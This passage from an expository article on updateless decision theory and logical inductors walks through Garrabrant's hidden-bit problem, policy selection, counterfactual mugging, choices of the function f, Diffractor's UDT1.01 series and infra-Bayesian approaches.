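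An agent that knows the bit learns separately from rounds where it is 0 and rounds where it is 1. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus, so the ten is worth 5 more. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0. As long as forced trials in the two cases are unrelated, the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes now, so the ten is again worth 5 more. The agent therefore takes the ten every time and averages about 10 per round. That is 45 less than it would get without knowing the bit, although the best use of the bit would have gained it 2.5.

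Garrabrant considers this a bad sign for the decision theory. Before learning the bit, the agent may be able to predict that it will take the ten either way. It would then want to commit to taking the five or replace its decision theory.

### Why a logical inductor has no prior to return to

A Bayesian agent can solve the problem with updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first described in 2009. The agent's prior gives each value of the bit a probability of one half. The agent uses that prior to compute the four averages in the table, picks the policy that averages 57.5, and follows it whatever the bit turns out to be. Learning the bit does no harm, because the agent can still use the prior.

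Garrabrant knew of no way to combine updateless choice with logical uncertainty. A logical inductor's prices depend on which traders have money, which changes as bets settle. It doesn't start with probabilities for every complete description of mathematics and then rule out the ones it refutes. Researchers had tried to build "universal inductors" with a prior the agent could go back to, but Garrabrant said these do not work for this purpose.

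The agent could instead use its current market to estimate what would follow if the digit had been different. But P_n assigns that possibility probability zero, so conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero, as it did with the ten-dollar bill. Exploration solved that earlier problem by making the agent take the ten, but no exploration rule can change a digit of π.

The agent could also consult an earlier market state, from before it knew the digit, but that state may lack useful prices for evaluating the offer. Alex Appel, posting as Diffractor (2024), tries in *UDT1.01* to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. The fifth post explains that by day n a logical inductor has priced only a limited number of sentences, roughly polynomial in n. The number of questions a later self might want to ask, such as how an action in some situation would affect expected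 utility, grows exponentially. The agent also can't price just one more sentence, because each trader's bets may depend on any other price, so it would have to work out the whole market.

### Trying policies before the market knows the coin

Policy selection partly avoids this by using the early market to evaluate a class of rounds instead of a single round. According to abramdemski's post, the agent learns to pay as long as the market cannot compute the coin's outcome within f(n) steps.

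Suppose again that there are 10,000 offers with different digits, but exploration now sets the agent's policy before it knows the digit. Exploration forces "pay if asked" in 1 per cent of rounds and "refuse if asked" in another 1 per cent. In the 100 or so rounds with the paying policy, the agent loses 100 dollars about 50 times and receives 10,000 dollars about 50 times. Its average is about 4,950 dollars, with a standard error of 505. The refusing policy averages zero, so the agent soon learns to pay.

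This works only if the record covers both results. If the agent counted only the rounds in which the predictor asked for money, the paying policy would average −100 dollars, just as the record of blackmail letters left out the rounds without a letter. The digits also have to differ. If every offer used the same losing digit, no round would bring a reward, and refusing would look better in the trials. Even an agent that receives a single offer needs comparable cases, such as simpler agents with offers that depend on other digits. The early market must also expect the current digit to be no more predictable than those other digits were.

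Garrabrant's hidden bits are easier in one respect, because they are random and the agent's market receives b_n only on day n. An early state of the market can't work out b_n in advance, however powerful it is. Trials of the four policies would therefore yield the averages in the table, and the agent could learn to take the five when the bit is 0 and the ten when it is 1.

Stuart Armstrong, commenting on the post, asked whether an agent could look for such offers at the beginning and decide at once, or commit to ignoring the coin. Demski replied that a market's initial beliefs aren't good enough to recognise these offers or decide what to do about them. An agent also can't always divide information into facts to use and facts to ignore. In the hidden-bit problem, an agent that ignored the bit could average at most 55. The best policy uses the bit in a way the agent chose before knowing it.

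### How early the agent should choose

The coin in an actual offer is computable, so the choice of f matters. Suppose a market needs 500 steps to make reasonably good estimates for policies and 1,000 steps to work out the coin's result. The table shows which rounds are suitable under two choices of f.

| | f(n) = √n | f(n) = log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates become good from round | 250,000 | about 10^150 |
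| Early state knows the coin from round | 1,000,000 | about 10^301 |

A slower f protects the agent for longer against learning the coin, but the agent also acts on poor estimates for longer. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent willing to pay on easier coins has to take stranger possibilities seriously. If the market could compute the coin in 300 steps, no f would help, because the market would already have computed the coin by the time its estimates were good.

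Demski asked in the post whether there was a principled way to avoid both the chaos of early beliefs and the knowledge that comes too late. Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that the agent could use P_f(f(n)) to decide how to use P_f(n), and then use P_f(n) to decide how to act on P_n. With f(n) = log₂ n rounded down, an agent in round 1,048,576 would start from a market that had run for only 4 steps and use it to direct one that had run for 20.

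Demski preferred to rely on human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore when it chooses. An AI that ignores too many facts could give up control to entities that we don't think exist. One that ignores too few could miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on this problem, replied that they had tried adding levels like Ngo's. Each level protects more against learning too much, but it also lets a less informed state make foolish decisions, and someone still has to decide how fast f should grow. Soto argued that no general rule can settle the question. To pick a market state that has learned neither too little nor too much, the agent would have to know which information it wants to learn. It could find that out by thinking for a long time, but by then it would have learned the information it wanted to avoid. Otherwise,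 it would have to be lucky enough to have started with a suitable prior.

This argument is informal, and it excludes only a rule that works everywhere. Soto accepts that experience or human intuition might show that some choices of f work well in the situations we meet in practice.

In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor proposes letting the early self think about each question for a time proportional to the question's length, instead of for a number of steps fixed by the round number. This might be 12 seconds for the trillionth digit of π and 15 for the quadrillionth. Neither is nearly enough to compute the digit, so the agent pays. If the coin is the third digit of π, or whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent knows the answer almost as soon as it has understood the question, so it keeps its money. Diffractor thinks it would be unfair to demand that an agent decide with less thought than it needs to understand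 the offer.

To make this possible, Diffractor redesigns the market so that it can price a long sentence on request. The sentences are arranged as if in a hotel, with those of length n on floor n. Traders carry money up from the ground floor and may look only at prices on the same floor or lower ones, from the same day or earlier, so any single price can be computed in finitely many steps. The drawback is that prices on very high floors are unreliable on a typical day, because the traders who could correct them have to wait a long time to get their money back.

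Another post in the series, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, considers which earlier self the agent should defer to. For effects on cases that didn't happen, Diffractor recommends the latest self that didn't yet know the result. A more recent self would see no point in paying, while a much earlier one would prefer to leave the decision until it knew more. The agent may still refuse to pay if paying turns out to matter far more than the chosen self expected, much as someone might break a promise in an emergency. The recommendation narrows the choice of earlier self for a single coin, but it doesn't guarantee that this self has good estimates.

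### Deciding beforehand whether to explore

A reader of *UDT1.01* objected that what matters is whether the predictor computed the digit in advance and would really have paid, not how hard the digit is to compute. An agent that doubts the predictor has something to learn, and a Bayesian agent can use its prior to decide whether learning it is worthwhile.

Suppose the agent gives a 0.5 per cent chance to the predictor being honest. Otherwise, the predictor takes the 100 dollars when it wins and pays nothing when it loses. For a single offer, the paying policy is worth

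0.005×4,950 + 0.995×(−50) = −25 dollars,

so the agent should refuse. With 1,000 offers from the same predictor, it can plan to pay until the first winning digit shows whether the reward arrives. If the predictor is dishonest, this costs about 100 dollars on average. If it is honest, the agent goes on paying and earns about 4.95 million. The plan is worth roughly 24,650 dollars.

An agent that decides only after computing each digit would never try this, because paying after a loss brings neither a reward nor any information about the predictor's honesty. The information comes in the winning rounds, and only to an agent that would have paid in the losing ones, so here the decision to explore has to be updateless too.

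The Bayesian agent needs no separate exploration rule, because its prior gives a value to every plan, including those it rejects. A logical inductor has to learn these values. If the early state P_f(n) can predict that the agent will always refuse, it has no reliable estimate of the experimental plan's value. This is the five-and-ten problem with policies in place of bills.

Policy selection solves it by forcing trials of policies, but the agent doesn't choose the rule that forces them. To decide whether that rule is worth having, the agent would need estimates for exploration rules it doesn't use. It could get those from a still earlier state with its own forced trials, but the same question would arise there. In the example for Ngo's proposal, the agent would go back to 20 steps, then 4, then 2, then 1. Eventually it has to accept an exploration rule it hasn't evaluated, or trust an earlier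 state with almost no information.

A prior ends this regress, but someone has to supply it. The first post in *UDT1.01* argues that updateless decision theory hides its learning in the prior, since a prior over problems with predictors must already contain a vast amount of information about how the world responds to policies. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, choosing between two actions each time and seeing one of two possible observations before every decision but the first. It could face 1,023 different situations, so it has 2^1,023 deterministic policies, or about 10^308. For each policy, there is a possible world that rewards it and punishes all the others. No agent can do well in every such world, and trying policies one at a time would take far too long.

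Diffractor concludes that researchers should study a smaller class of worlds, in which an agent can learn by experiment who is predicting it, how well, and which commitments are worth making. The agent in the example could learn whether the predictor was honest because one winning round settled the question for all the others. Without such regularities, it would have learned nothing from its trials.

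Soto has a related worry about priors. If the agent in the example had given the honest predictor a probability of only one in 100,000, the experimental plan would have been worth about −50 dollars, so the agent would have refused every offer and never found out that it was wrong. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto accepts that updateless choice is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximise expected value under a given prior. But Soto expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, because mistaken priors will trap some of them and they will coordinate less well with one another.

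A commenter in a related thread, *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, thought that updatelessness should cure such problems, since a trapped prior is a symptom of bad reasoning. Soto answered that a prior can include doubts about itself but has to end somewhere, probably long before the agent knows enough to commit itself permanently. Demski and Garrabrant similarly argue that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, and that an agent smaller than its world has to be able to think of new possibilities. Policy selection has this limitation too. Demski suggested that a chosen policy might imitate a better one by consulting the market about it, but the agent still couldn't reconsider its choice of policy as it learned more.

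Infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning, replaces the single prior with a set of possible environments and picks the policy with the best worst case. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that it basically solves problems such as counterfactual mugging. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains that infra-Bayesian agents remain consistent after an observation by keeping track of the probability of reaching their present situation and the expected utility from the cases that didn't happen.

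For the original offer, an agent that has lost would remember that it had a one-half probability of losing. In an environment where the predictor expects payment, it would also remember 5,000 dollars of expected utility from winning. If one excludes environments where the prediction is wrong, paying is worth 5,000 − 50 = 4,950 dollars and refusing is worth nothing, as before the agent knew the digit. Such an agent can make an updateless choice and still learn, but someone has to choose the set of environments at the start. A good worst case also doesn't guarantee that the agent will try every policy.

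Diffractor hoped to give a logical inductor enough early beliefs to do without a complete prior, but hadn't managed to fit the redesigned market into the updateless algorithm. One obstacle resembles Garrabrant's rich trader. Very little money can move a price to an extreme if no one trades against it. A trader could therefore make it seem, at almost no cost, that the agent's behaviour in many future situations matters greatly to its earlier selves, and so lock in terrible decisions. An auction might prevent this by making traders put down real money for such claims, but Diffractor had not worked out how to build one. Diffractor planned ten posts and promised the algorithm in the eighth, but the series index lists five.
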